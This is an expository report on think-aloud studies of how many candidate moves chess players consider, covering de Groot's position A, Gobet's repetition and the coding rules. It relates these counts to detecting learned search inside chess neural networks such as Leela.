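# How Many Candidate Moves Chess Players Consider, and What That Implies for Search in Neural Networks

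## The chess experiments and the question they raise about neural networks

Chess players choosing a move examine only some of the legal moves, which they call candidate moves. Psychologists have tried to count these, mostly by asking players to think aloud about a position and writing down what they say. Adriaan de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965) contains the best-known records of this kind, from sessions he held between 1938 and 1943 with some of the strongest players in the world. Fernand Gobet's *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998) reports a 1986 repetition with a larger group of Swiss players.

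These records bear on the question of how neural networks choose chess moves. Some networks choose good moves without a separate program to try the moves out. Such a network may have learned a great many patterns and simply output the move that matches them. Or it may have learned to search, which would mean that somewhere between input and output it represents several possible moves, computes where they lead and selects the best. If it does search, the candidate moves should leave traces inside the network, and a researcher looking for them needs some idea of how many to expect. Strong human players are a natural source for that number, since they choose well without being able to examine every possibility.

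The question also interests AI alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems to the purposes people intend and worry about networks that learn to optimise internally. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) start from the definition in an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They also admit that nobody has a clear picture of what learned search would look like. Chess makes the problem easier to study because anyone can list the possible moves and often say which is best.

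### De Groot's sessions

De Groot was a psychology student at the University of Amsterdam and an active international player when he began his experiments. In the autumn of 1938, the AVRO tournament brought eight of the world's best players to the Netherlands, and Paul Keres, Alexander Alekhine, Salo Flohr, Reuben Fine and Max Euwe took part. He continued the experiments in 1939 aboard the ships that took players to and from the Tournament of Nations in Buenos Aires, where Savielly Tartakower became the sixth grandmaster to participate. Other duties then interrupted the work until 1943, when de Groot ran a new series with Dutch players. The book first appeared in Dutch in 1946, as his dissertation.

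Alekhine and Euwe were both world champions. The subjects below grandmaster level were four Dutch masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five strong Amsterdam players at roughly the American "expert" level, and five weaker players, three of them psychologists. De Groot was also a subject, but he used his own reports only to illustrate what he had found in the others.

In the main series, the player turned away while the experimenter set up an unfamiliar position from a real game on an ordinary board. The player then sat down behind the pieces, with the experimenter across the table like an opponent. He had to find and play a move as if the position had arisen in his own tournament game, and think out loud throughout. De Groot wanted to hear the failed attempts as much as the good ones: "Please voice everything that comes into your head regardless of its correctness." If a player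 fell silent for long, the experimenter asked what he was thinking. The session ended only when the player made a move on the board. Saying "I would play this" did not end it, and quite a few players said it about moves they did not then play.

The experimenter had no tape recorder and wrote everything down by hand, so players had to state each move explicitly instead of muttering "he takes, I take". Psychologists call the resulting text a protocol.

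De Groot listed several ways in which his experiments differed from real chess. The players had not reached the positions through their own play and did not know the plans behind them, which bothered Keres. The grandmasters had little at stake and rarely concentrated for more than five or ten minutes. After nine minutes on one position, Alekhine named the move he would play "in case of time pressure", which de Groot took to mean that he would have worked much harder in a serious game. Some amateurs tried too hard, treating the session as an examination with a hidden winning move. Speaking slowed most players down and made them organise their thoughts more than usual. Flohr found it very difficult and kept falling silent, but Euwe thought his protocols gave a fair picture of his thinking.

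De Groot concluded that none of this seriously distorted the results, partly because masters who came back for several positions, and so had time to get used to the procedure, produced protocols much like everyone else's. This is decent evidence about how the players thought but weaker evidence about how much they considered, since a grandmaster who stops after six relaxed minutes may well have looked at less than he would with a title at stake.

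### Position A

The main series used 17 positions, 14 of them only once. Nineteen players worked on position A, so most later comparisons rest on it. Position A comes from a game de Groot won in April 1936, in the preliminaries of the Dutch championship. Six players worked on position B, an endgame in which Black needs a long-range plan, and five worked on position C, a complicated middlegame.

```
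8  . . r . . r k .
7  p p . . b p . p
6  . q b . p n p .
5  . . . n N . B .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  P . N Q . . . .
2  B P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . R K .

   a b c d e f g h
```

*Position A, White to move. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters Black's: K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn. A letter and a number name each square, so White's queen stands on d3.*

In position A, White has 56 legal moves, meaning moves the rules permit. This is well above the average of 38 that de Groot found around the 23rd move when he tabulated positions from a collection of master games, with half the positions between 32 and 43. He distinguished legal moves from good moves, and both from the moves a player actually chooses among. All 56 are *base moves*, meaning moves playable at once, but a base move becomes a candidate only when someone considers it.

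One of the 56 moves, taking the knight on d5 with the bishop on a2, wins by force. Only that knight protects Black's bishop on e7, and White's next moves depend on how Black recaptures.

- If the knight on f6 recaptures, White's knight on c3 takes on d5 in its turn and attacks the queen. Black has to take back, and White then captures the bishop on e7 for nothing.
- If the bishop on c6 recaptures, White exchanges pieces on f6 and d5 and puts a knight on d7, where it attacks queen and rook together. White ends up with a rook for a knight.
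- That leaves the pawn on e6. After it recaptures, Black's knight on f6 can hardly move and the bishop on c6 has lost its open diagonal. White's queen goes to f3 with a much better game.

De Groot found a forced win from there too, but it is many moves long, and the grandmasters did not need it to choose the capture. For many of the weaker players, the hard part was seeing the capture as a serious possibility, since it gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight.

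Chess writers sometimes use "move" for one side's turn and sometimes for a pair of turns. A *ply* is one side's turn. The bishop capture, the pawn's recapture and the queen's move to f3 make three plies. The *principal variation* is the line in which both sides play their best moves. In de Groot's analysis, it begins with those three plies, then Black's queen retreats to d8 and White's rook moves from c1 to e1.

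### Gobet's repetition

Gobet is a Swiss cognitive psychologist and an International Master, the title below grandmaster. In 1986 he gave position A to 51 Swiss players and excluded three who already knew it. The other 48 heard de Groot's instruction in French or German and thought aloud into a tape recorder. They had at most 30 minutes, which was longer than any of de Groot's players took.

Gobet had collected the protocols for another purpose, at the end of a study on how players react when they can or cannot see a link between their actions and the results. Beforehand, every player took a short computer lesson on positions with an "isolated queen's pawn". Position A has one, on d4. Gobet thought it unlikely, from what the players said afterwards, that the preparation had changed how they thought, and the experimental treatment made no significant difference to the variables he measured.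 Still, unlike de Groot's players, his had just studied this type of position.

Gobet could also sort his players by *Elo rating*, a numerical scale of playing strength that did not exist when de Groot did his work. One standard deviation is about 200 points, and a player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score about three points in every four games. Gobet formed four groups of twelve, from class B players (1600 to 1800) up to masters (2200 to 2450). Later estimates put de Groot's six grandmasters between 2560 and 2690 in their best years, and his four masters between 2440 and 2480. The two samples overlap only in part, because Gobet had nobody of Alekhine's class and de Groot collected few protocols from ordinary club players.

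### Networks, and the search that runs outside them

A *policy network* takes a chess position as input and gives a probability to each legal move. The most important one for this report is part of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) call Leela the strongest neural chess engine available today in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues chose Leela's network for the experiments in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which a later section describes. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word. The version they studied has 15 layers.

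A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. A description of the board goes in, each layer transforms the previous layer's result, and the move probabilities come out. For position A there would be 56 of them, and the simplest way to play is to choose the move with the highest probability. Nothing loops back during the pass. NicholasKees and janus argue that this limits search, because a transformer can perform at most a fixed number of steps one after another, and a routine that it needs twice has to exist twice, in different layers. A network with those limits can hardly work through every move in turn. If it searches at all, it has to be selective, which is one more reason to study human players.

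In normal use, Leela runs a *tree search* around its network, an ordinary program that keeps a branching record of positions with the current one at the root. Sandmann and colleagues describe how the parts fit together. The policy part of the network gives each move from a position a starting preference. A second output, the value head, predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The program repeatedly goes down the tree, visiting moves more often if they have a higher starting preference or a better predicted outcome. When the search stops, the engine plays the root move with the most visits.

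Candidates are easy to count in this outer search because the program records how many times it visits each root move. But the search takes many forward passes, and the program compares moves entirely outside the network. The open question is what happens within a single pass.

Leela's training gives some reason to suspect that the network does part of the search internally. The policy head learns to reproduce the share of visits that each root move received in the outer search, so the network has to produce in one pass a result that took the engine many passes. It could do this by searching internally or through very good pattern recognition, and the training method does not determine which a network learns.

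### Looking ahead, searching, and two ways to count

Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from search. *Look-ahead* means using information about future moves to choose the present one, and it requires only a single line of play. *Search*, as used from here on, also compares the outcomes of alternative moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later asked whether the same network represents one line or several.

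Position A can illustrate both look-ahead and search. Suppose a player imagines the bishop capturing on d5, the pawn recapturing and the queen moving to f3, likes the result and plays the capture. The player has looked ahead with one candidate move. Now suppose the player also imagines capturing on d5 with the knight first, after which Black's knight recaptures, the bishop takes it, and Black escapes by capturing the other white bishop on g5. If the player prefers the bishop capture because the knight line gains less, the player has searched, with two candidates.

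A trace of a future move inside a network is therefore evidence of look-ahead, but not by itself of search. For example, the queen's move to f3 is the third ply of the winning line, but White could also play it immediately. An investigator who found a trace of it would still have to determine whether the network represented the move as an alternative to the bishop capture or as a follow-up to it.

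NicholasKees and janus raise a deeper difficulty. People often search over something more abstract than complete solutions, such as the threats that any good plan must deal with. A network might do the same, and an investigator who looked only for candidate moves could then miss the search.

Even when there are clearly several candidates, "how many?" can mean two things. The *total count* is the number of different base moves considered over one decision. The *simultaneous count* is the number of candidate moves represented at the same moment, or at the same layer of a network. Suppose a player examines the bishop capture, then the knight capture, then a quiet rook move, and finally returns to the bishop capture and plays it. The total count is three, since the return adds no new move. The simultaneous count may have stayed at one, or it may have been two if the player kept the bishop capture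 in mind as a standard while trying the others. We can't tell which from the spoken words alone. Now suppose a network has traces of the bishop and knight captures in its fifth layer, and of the bishop capture and the rook move in its tenth. Its total count is three and its simultaneous count is two.

De Groot and Gobet counted all the different moves each player considered during a decision that lasted minutes. Inspecting one layer of a network gives a count of the moves represented at the same time. The two counts could differ even if the player and the network chose their moves in exactly the same way.

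## Counting the moves a player considers

During a protocol, a player names moves, drops them, returns to them and comments on the position in general. To get a total count of the moves considered, de Groot looked only at the first move in each stretch of analysis. If a player says that the bishop takes on d5, the pawn recaptures and the queen goes to f3, only the bishop capture counts, because the other two moves are consequences of it.

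Gobet later used almost the same procedure on his tape recordings. It has four steps.

1. Write out what the player said and find the point where he stops taking in the position and starts trying out moves. De Groot called everything before that point the first phase, or the phase of orientation.
2. Cut the rest into *episodes*. An episode is one stretch of analysis that starts from a base move, and de Groot called its beginning a "fresh start".
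3. List the base moves in the order in which the episodes begin.
4. Cross out the repeats and count what remains.

The player's final announcement of his move is not an episode. De Groot wrote it at the end of the list but left it out of the totals.

The second step takes the most care. A new base move always opens a new episode if the player is seriously trying it and not just mentioning it in passing. The decision is harder when a player finishes one line and begins again with the same base move. He may only be taking the next branch of the same analysis, for example by looking at the pawn recapture after the knight recapture. De Groot therefore wanted some sign that the player's view of the problem had changed in between. He looked for a new judgement of the whole position, a remark that was not part of the calculation, or a pause.

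### Three totals from one list

De Groot's worked example is the protocol of C2, one of his five weaker players, who spent 16 minutes on position A. After the orientation phase, C2 made ten starts. In the first three, he considered taking the knight on d5 with the knight from c3. He then looked at pushing the h-pawn to h4, moving a rook to c2, the knight capture again, moving the bishop to h6, the h-pawn again, and the bishop move twice more. He finally played the bishop to h6.

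De Groot gave each move a letter, with earlier letters for better moves. Initials are easier to follow, so here K stands for the knight capture, P for the pawn move, R for the rook move and B for the bishop move.

```
Fresh starts           N  = 10    K  K  K  P  R  K  B  P  B  B
Successive proposals   n  =  7    K        P  R  K  B  P  B
Different moves        n0 =  4    K        P  R     B
```

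N is the number of fresh starts. To get n, the number of successive proposals, de Groot counted consecutive starts with the same move as one, so the three Ks at the beginning became a single K and the two Bs at the end a single B. To get n0, the total number of different moves, he counted each move only once, however often the player came back to it.

The differences between these totals measure how often the player went back over old ground. A *re-investigation* is a new episode on a base move that the player has already examined. It is immediate if no other base move came in between, and non-immediate if one did. De Groot wrote *c* for the number of immediate re-investigations and *r* for the number of non-immediate ones:

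- c = N − n
- r = n − n0
- so N − n0 = c + r

For C2, c is 10 − 7 = 3, counting the second and third looks at the knight capture and the last look at the bishop move. His r is 7 − 4 = 3, because he left the knight capture, the pawn move and the bishop move and returned to each of them once. So six of his ten starts were on moves he had already examined, and someone who reported ten "moves considered" would overstate C2's total count by a factor of two and a half. A later section discusses why players re-examine moves.

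An r of 3 could also come from a player who returned three times to a single move, so de Groot added four smaller counts to separate such cases. Two count the different moves that the player re-investigated immediately (2 for C2) and non-immediately (3). The other two are the longest unbroken run of starts on one move (3) and the largest number of separate times any move came up (2).

De Groot admitted that a list of base moves reflects the player's thinking "only in a fragmentary way". It leaves out general plans and the moments between episodes when a player sums up what he has found and decides what to look at next. Its advantage is that anyone with the transcript and the rules can check it.

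### A complete protocol, coded

Gobet printed one of his protocols in full, with his coding. The player, S21, was 24 years old and had an Elo rating of 2001, which put him at the bottom of the expert group. He thought about position A for 13 minutes and then pushed his b-pawn to b4. Gobet scored the move 1 on a scale from 0 (a losing move) to 5 (the winning move).

S21 used the first two minutes for orientation. He noticed White's isolated pawn, liked the knight on e5 and decided to avoid exchanges and attack the king. Gobet divided the remaining eleven minutes into twelve episodes. The lengths below come from Gobet's diagram of the protocol, which has a row for each episode and a column for each ply.

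| Episode | Base move | Longest line, in plies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop takes f6 | 4 | New |
| 2 | Rook from f1 to e1 | 1 | New |
| 3 | Rook from f1 to d1 | 1 | New |
| 4 | Bishop to h6 | 1 | New |
| 5 | Knight takes d5 | 5 | New |
| 6 | Pawn to b4 | 1 | New |
| 7 | Knight to c4 | 1 | New |
| 8 | Knight takes d5 | 1 | Non-immediate re-investigation |
| 9 | None | 1 | No base move |
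| 10 | Queen to d2 | 8 | New |
| 11 | Queen to d2 | 9 | Immediate re-investigation |
| 12 | Pawn to b4 | 9 | Non-immediate re-investigation |

Eight base moves are marked as new, so S21's total count is eight. The winning move, taking on d5 with the bishop, is not among them. S21 imagined this bishop capturing on d5 in episodes 5, 11 and 12, but always a few plies into a line that began with another move. If the count had included every move he mentioned, a reader might have wrongly concluded that he considered playing the winning move immediately and rejected it.

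Episode 9 has no base move because S21 was worrying about a threat. He asked whether Black's queen could safely take the pawn on b2, without saying what White would have played first. Gobet filled the gap with a "no-move", a placeholder for a skipped turn. Episode 10 has three more no-moves, where S21 moved his queen to d2 and went straight on to White's next move, as if Black had passed.

These placeholders seem to be behind several small slips in Gobet's arithmetic.

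- Gobet gives the number of base moves as 8, explaining that the no-move does not count. But he then works out the rate per minute as 9 divided by 13, which is 0.69. With 8 moves the rate is 0.62.
- The total of 52 positions includes all four no-moves. Without them it is 48.
- The sum of the longest lines appears first as 44 and then as 46, and the printed average of 3.66 plies fits the 44. The diagram gives 46 with the no-moves and 42 without them, as in the table above.

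None of this changes the total of eight, but if Gobet was equally inconsistent in preparing his group results, some players' totals could be one move too high.

De Groot's formulas help catch this kind of mistake. Twelve episodes minus eight different moves would imply four re-investigations, but Gobet lists only three. The extra one comes from counting episode 9, which has no base move and so can't be a fresh start in de Groot's sense. Without it, N is 11, n is 10 and n0 is 8, so c is 1 and r is 2, which agrees with Gobet's list.

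### De Groot's averages

De Groot calculated these totals for 46 protocols. In position B he asked players for two moves in a row and made the opponent's reply himself, so B appears twice in the table.

| Position | Protocols | Legal moves | Fresh starts (N) | Successive proposals (n) | Different moves per player (n0) | Different moves, all players together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 56 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 22 |
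| B, first move | 6 | 35 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| B, second move | 5 | 40 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 37 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Other positions | 11 | – | 8.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | – |

On average, a player considered four or five different moves in about 15 minutes. After the orientation, he made a fresh start roughly every minute and a half and switched to a different base move about every two minutes.

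The total number of moves a player considers does not rise with the number of legal moves. Position A has one and a half times as many legal moves as position C, yet players considered slightly fewer moves in A. On average, they considered about 9 percent of the legal moves in A and at the first move of B, and 15 percent in C. A percentage taken from one position would therefore be a poor guide to another, so it is safer to quote the number of moves considered.

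The last column gives the number of different moves the players considered between them. In position A, the 19 players considered 22 different moves, although the average player considered fewer than five. On average, only about four of the 19 considered each move, so they were clearly not all choosing from the same short list. In position C, five players considered ten moves between them, and on average nearly three of the five considered each move. The combined figure also depends on the number of players, because each additional player may consider a move that nobody else did. Using 22 as the number of moves one player considers in position A would overestimate the average by a factor of more than four.

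The number of moves considered also varies a good deal around the average. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever considered eleven moves in position A, and nobody else in the 46 protocols considered more than nine. But in another position, he spent three minutes and considered only one. The next section covers how much of this variation comes from the player's strength and how much from the position.

De Groot left three protocols out of the averages. In one, C2 answered the experimenter's move in position B immediately, so the protocol contained only his decision. In another, a master kept looking in vain for a winning combination and returned 13 times to moves he had left, while no other player did so more than seven times. The third was Cortlever's protocol for a position so strategic that he thought almost entirely in plans, and de Groot judged that a list of moves would not represent his thinking.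 These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that the averages describe decisions in which the player tried out specific moves. We can learn little from them about moves played on sight or choices between plans.

### Where the coder has to decide

De Groot acknowledged that he had classified the protocols largely by his own judgement, based on long chess experience, common sense and psychological theory. Several of a coder's decisions can change the result.

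De Groot's treatment of the orientation phase probably affects the total count most. He did not count a move that a player named in this phase, or while summing up between episodes, unless the player later investigated it. He marked these uncounted moves with a zero in his tables. This affects a large part of each protocol, since orientation took up nearly a quarter of the lines, or a little over three minutes.

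For S21, the rule removes the first move he thought of. Less than two minutes in, he proposed moving his knight to e4, said this was dangerous because of Black's bishop on c6, and promised himself to check it later. He never did, so the knight move doesn't count. The bishop's move to h6 counts, as episode 4, because of when he mentioned it, not because he gave it more thought. He spent six seconds on it and said only that it didn't look good, which is a weaker reason than the one he gave for doubting the knight move.

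With the knight move included, S21's total count would be nine. For four of his eight base moves (the two rook moves, the bishop's move to h6 and the knight's move to c4), S21 never imagined a reply by Black, so a coder who required at least one reply would count only four moves. The same 13 minutes can thus give a total of four, eight or nine. Nine is the more suitable count for someone who wants to know how many moves the player noticed, while four is closer to the number he calculated.

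A stricter rule lowers some players' counts more than others. C2 imagined at least one reply to each of his four moves, so his count stays at four, while S21's falls from eight to four. A comparison between players, or between a player and a network, therefore needs to use the same rule for both.

It is also hard to say exactly where orientation ends, because players pass gradually from listing possible moves to analysing them. De Groot conceded that any boundary was somewhat arbitrary, and Gobet repeats the warning. The choice of boundary can change the counts. For Cortlever's protocol on position B, De Groot described a narrow orientation phase that ends after about nine lines of the transcript and a broad one that ends after 19. In the lines between, Cortlever briefly tried a king move and a rook move. De Groot's list starts after the broad ending and gives N = 14, n = 12 and n0 = 7. If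 it started after the narrow ending, N would be 16 and n would be 14, but n0 would still be seven because Cortlever returned to both moves later.

The same thing happens with C2, who mentioned the bishop move to h6 while he was still getting to know the position. Counting that mention as a start would raise N from 10 to 11 and r from 3 to 4, but n0 would remain 4. Moving the boundary changes n0 only when a player names a move early and then forgets it, as S21 did.

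Plans are harder to fit into a list of moves. Early in the same protocol, Cortlever described attacking along the edge of the board by advancing the knight's pawn and then the rook's pawn, moving his king out of the way and bringing a rook to the corner. The first step of this plan is a legal move, but he never examined it as a move to play immediately, and de Groot's list does not include it. Adding it would raise Cortlever's total from seven to eight.

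Newell and Simon (1964) counted plans more readily than de Groot did. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, they analysed the tape-recorded protocol of a college chess-club player who worked on position A for almost 17 minutes. They divided it into 25 episodes, beginning with orientation. In one episode the player thought about doubling his rooks on the c-file, and in another about advancing his king-side pawns, without a definite first move in either case. Newell and Simon gave each plan its own episode, as they did for the captures. They counted 23 starts and eight different first moves. Their summary of the episodes contains only about six definite first moves that the player tried out, so the eight seem to include both plans. De Groot's rules would probably have given a total nearer six.

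Newell and Simon also had to separate moves the player considered from relationships he merely saw on the board. He remarked that his bishop on a2 was bearing down on the knight. A little later he said that the bishop could take the knight, and went on to Black's answer. Both remarks concern the same capture, but Newell and Simon coded only the second as a move under consideration. The distinction matters most during orientation, when players often go through which pieces attack which. Counting each attack as a possible capture would add many candidates that the player had never thought of playing. Newell and Simon found the distinction easy to apply to this protocol.

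Newell and Simon had trouble interpreting a passage in which the player said "knight takes knight" and then "bishop takes knight". In position A, both captures on d5 are legal first moves for White, so the player might have been replacing one candidate with another, which would add two candidates to the count. But Black can also answer the knight capture by recapturing with a bishop, so the player might have been following a single line, which would add only one. Newell and Simon chose the only reading that made sense of the whole passage, though they warned that such remarks can be truly ambiguous. After a player had moved, de Groot often asked him about unclear parts of the protocol.

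The number of fresh starts depends even more on the coder than the number of different moves does. Newell and Simon counted 23 fresh starts for the club player, while the highest count in de Groot's 46 protocols was 21. The club player may have started over more often than de Groot's subjects, but the coding rules also differed. Newell and Simon divided the protocol mainly where the player returned to the position on the board, whereas de Groot did not count a return to the same move as a fresh start without further signs.

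A recent Polish experiment shows how much the two numbers can differ. Przewoźnik and Biela (2024), in *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment*, adopted de Groot's list of letters for a study of 16 strong players. They describe N as the number of fresh starts but also equate it with the number of branches in the player's tree of analysis. In their sample protocol, each branch gets its own letter, even if it differs from the one before only in a late reply. The player considered three first moves, but the list has 27 entries. De Groot would have merged many of these, because he did not count another branch of the same analysis, by itself, as a fresh start.

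Przewoźnik and Biela also give a made-up list of 20 starts, with six different moves, to illustrate their measures. They report 11 successive proposals, but counting the letters in their list gives 12, so c is 8 and r is 6. Using the printed 11 would give 9 and 5.

Values of N from different studies are therefore comparable only if the coders divided the protocols in the same way. The total count is much less sensitive to this choice, because a repeated letter adds nothing to it. It still depends on whether the coder includes plans, passing mentions and moves without a reply. No coding rule can recover a move that the player considered but never said aloud.

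## Choosing the human figure: skill, position and thinking time

The number of moves players consider varies widely, even under a single set of coding rules. Of the 48 Swiss players Gobet tested on position A, some considered at most three base moves and others at least nine. Anyone comparing a network with a human figure therefore has to choose the player's strength, the kind of position and the thinking time.

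### Gobet's four groups

| Group | Average Elo rating | Different base moves | Mean depth, in plies | Positions visited | Minutes of thought | Quality of the move played, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 3.2 (2.7) | 5.0 (2.3) | 58.0 (51.0) | 11.3 (7.4) | 4.6 (0.8) |
| Experts | 2101 | 4.8 (2.2) | 4.6 (1.9) | 58.3 (35.8) | 14.9 (6.6) | 3.3 (1.2) |
| Class A | 1903 | 6.5 (2.8) | 3.7 (2.1) | 56.8 (33.4) | 18.5 (9.2) | 2.3 (1.3) |
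| Class B | 1699 | 4.8 (2.9) | 2.9 (1.1) | 33.9 (33.8) | 16.7 (8.6) | 2.5 (1.5) |

*Averages for position A, with twelve players in each group and a limit of 30 minutes. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much the players in a group varied.*

Mean depth is the length of the longest line in each episode, averaged over all of a player's episodes. The positions visited are all those the player reached in his imagination.

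Class A players considered twice as many moves as masters. But Class B players, the weakest group, considered no more moves than experts, so the number does not fall steadily as players get stronger.

Gobet first tested all four groups together. The differences in base moves were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in twenty. When he compared the groups in pairs, only the gap between masters and Class A players was significant. Mean depth also differed significantly overall, but the only significant gap between pairs was between masters and Class B players. Thinking time and positions visited did not differ significantly, and the experts did not differ significantly from any other group on any measure.

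There is fair evidence that masters consider fewer moves than Class A players in this position, but only a hint that they consider fewer than experts. Even the significant result for base moves only just passed the usual threshold, and Gobet ran about fifteen tests of this kind.

Players within each group also varied a lot. Seven of the twelve masters considered between one and three moves. Five of the Class A players considered between nine and eleven, and the other seven averaged fewer than five, so the group's average of 6.5 describes hardly any of them. The averages are also uncertain because each group had only twelve players. The true average for masters of this strength could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.

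Gobet took the masters' short lists as support for the theory that strong players recognise good moves quickly and so have fewer to examine. The position probably also shortened their lists, because it contains a forced win. If Gobet scored the moves in whole points, the masters' average score of 4.6 and standard deviation of 0.8 fit only one set of scores, in which nine of the twelve played the winning move. Only six of the other 36 players found it. A player who has found a win has little reason to consider other moves, and Gobet himself suggested that position A may be too easy for masters. The masters' figure of 3.2 may therefore be too low for positions where no move stands out.

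Experts and Class B players considered the same number of moves on average, so a short list of candidates is not in itself a sign of skill. But the experts looked nearly two plies further ahead, visited many more positions and chose somewhat better moves. If a network represented about five candidates, we could not tell from that number alone whether it chose moves like an expert or like a weak club player. Depth would be a better guide, though it also varied between individual players. The longest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a Class A player who, in Gobet's view, did not know when to stop.

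### De Groot's much smaller groups

Gobet calculated the same measures for 14 of de Groot's protocols on position A. The five grandmasters considered 4.2 moves on average, the two masters 8.0, the five experts 3.4 and the two weaker players 6.0.

De Groot's masters averaged 8.0 moves, far more than the Swiss masters' 3.2. There were only two of them, and given their average and standard deviation (4.2), their individual totals must have been 5 and 11. Gobet found that his Swiss masters considered significantly fewer moves than de Groot's masters, but this result depends on one unusually thorough player, Cortlever, whose total was 11. The weaker players' 6.0 is likewise the average of two totals, 4 for C2 and 8 for the other player.

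Groups of five are only slightly better. De Groot's grandmasters considered 0.8 more moves on average than his experts, but the players varied so much that two groups of five would have to differ by nearly three moves for an experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. So these protocols cannot show whether grandmasters consider more moves than experts, fewer, or the same number. The true average for grandmasters could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.

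De Groot's 14 players considered 4.7 moves on average and Gobet's 48 considered 4.8, although the two men worked more than forty years apart, in different languages and with different recording methods. "About five" is therefore a good figure for a mixed group of serious players in position A. The figures for particular levels of skill are much less certain.

### What de Groot did and did not show about skill

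De Groot famously found that stronger players do not search much differently from weaker ones. In work published between 1985 and 1992, the psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had hardly studied weak players. Chassy and Gobet (2011) explain in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are rated about 600 Elo points above the average player. Holding also argued that de Groot had too few subjects to detect differences that might exist.

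The subjects' identities support Holding. De Groot's original Dutch dissertation, *Het denken van den schaker* (1946), lists the five players he placed just below the masters. Three had been champions of the Amsterdam chess federation, and a fourth was the city's 17-year-old school champion. They were amateurs, but stronger than most club players.

In *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that authors frequently miscite de Groot as having compared experts with novices. Even Gobet, in the introduction to his own study, writes that de Groot found no difference in most features of search between top players and "amateurs", though later in the same paper he limits the finding to players of at least expert strength. De Groot's protocols are therefore poor support for any claim that the number of candidate moves is the same at every level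 of skill.

Holding also argued that strong players search both deeper and wider than weak ones. For depth, he relied partly on a 1981 experiment by Neil Charness. According to Gobet, Charness gave players rated from 1284 to 2004 up to ten minutes per position and found that average search depth grew by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points. Gobet's own players gained about 0.6 plies for the same rating difference. Charness suspected that depth stops growing at some high level of skill, since de Groot's grandmasters did not look much further ahead than de Groot's experts.

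According to the website CogSci Summaries, the older players in Charness's protocols considered fewer base moves than the younger ones but looked equally far ahead. They also mentioned the best moves less often, which weakened his first idea that older players might be better at coming up with good moves. It seemed more likely that they settled on a move and skipped the final check of the alternatives. A shorter list can therefore mean less checking rather than better judgement, and age is another way in which human samples differ.

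In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) defended against Holding the theory that chess skill rests on recognising thousands of familiar patterns of pieces. They accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but found no evidence that they search wider. In the theory, players recognise patterns both in the current position and in positions they imagine several moves ahead, and these patterns suggest moves to examine. Gobet and Simon thought Holding had misunderstood the theory to mean that strong players are better only because familiar patterns suggest better base moves to them.

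Gobet and Simon also responded to a 1982 experiment in which Holding and Reynolds showed players positions with the pieces placed at random. Stronger players did not remember these positions any better after a few seconds, but they searched them more effectively for the best move. Holding concluded that something other than pattern recognition must explain their skill. Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test on the position shown cannot measure which patterns a player recognises later in a line.

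If "wider" means considering more base moves, the Swiss protocols support Gobet and Simon, since the masters considered the fewest. But a player can also search widely after the first move, by considering many replies to it, as strong players did in the protocols that Campitelli later collected.

### Harder positions

The relation between skill and search may also change among the strongest players. Gobet describes a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, who gave players ten minutes for each of several tactical positions. Masters rated about 2200 visited the most positions, 52 on average. A stronger International Master and a grandmaster visited only 23 and looked less far ahead. Gobet quotes only the number of positions and the depth, and we can't work out the number of candidates from these, because a player could reach 52 positions from two base moves or from ten.

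Campitelli and Gobet (2004) suspected that earlier studies had underestimated how much strong players can search because they used simple positions. They used complex positions and found that depth, speed and the number of positions visited all rose steeply with skill. Their strong masters sometimes reached values ten times as high as those in earlier studies. These results again measure the amount of search and don't show how many base moves the players considered.

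Campitelli's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), which Gobet supervised, does give the base moves for what appears to be the same experiment. He recorded one grandmaster (Elo 2550), one International Master (2500), one expert (2100) and one Class B player (1750). Each player had up to 30 minutes for each of three positions. The first was de Groot's position C, where no single move is clearly best. The second was a composed endgame, and the third was a middlegame from a 1984 game. Campitelli told the players that the second and third positions each had exactly one solution, which they had to find.

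| Position | Grandmaster | International Master | Expert | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's position C | 13 (310) | 9 (374) | 8 (144) | 9 (90) |
| Composed endgame | 4 (313) | 4 (385) | 2 (186) | 14 (86) |
| Middlegame with one solution | 4 (487) | 1 (456) | 6 (128) | – |

*Different base moves, with positions visited in brackets. A technical problem made the Class B player's third protocol unusable.*

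The table has only one player at each level, so it can't show how the number of candidates depends on skill, but it does show that the same player's number can vary widely between positions. The grandmaster considered 13 moves in position C and four in each of the others, while the International Master's count ranged from nine to one. A shorter list didn't mean less searching, since both players visited the most positions in their search when they considered their fewest base moves, or tied for their fewest.

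The International Master considered only one candidate move in the middlegame, but he spent half an hour on it and visited 456 positions after it, comparing different replies and continuations. Someone who judged a network only by whether it compares candidate moves would miss almost all of a search like his.

Campitelli also counted the branches in each player's analysis, excluding repetitions. The grandmaster and the International Master averaged about 43 per position, while the expert averaged 18 and the Class B player about 20. Campitelli concluded that the masters searched more widely. This need not contradict Gobet and Simon, because most of the extra branches came after the first move.

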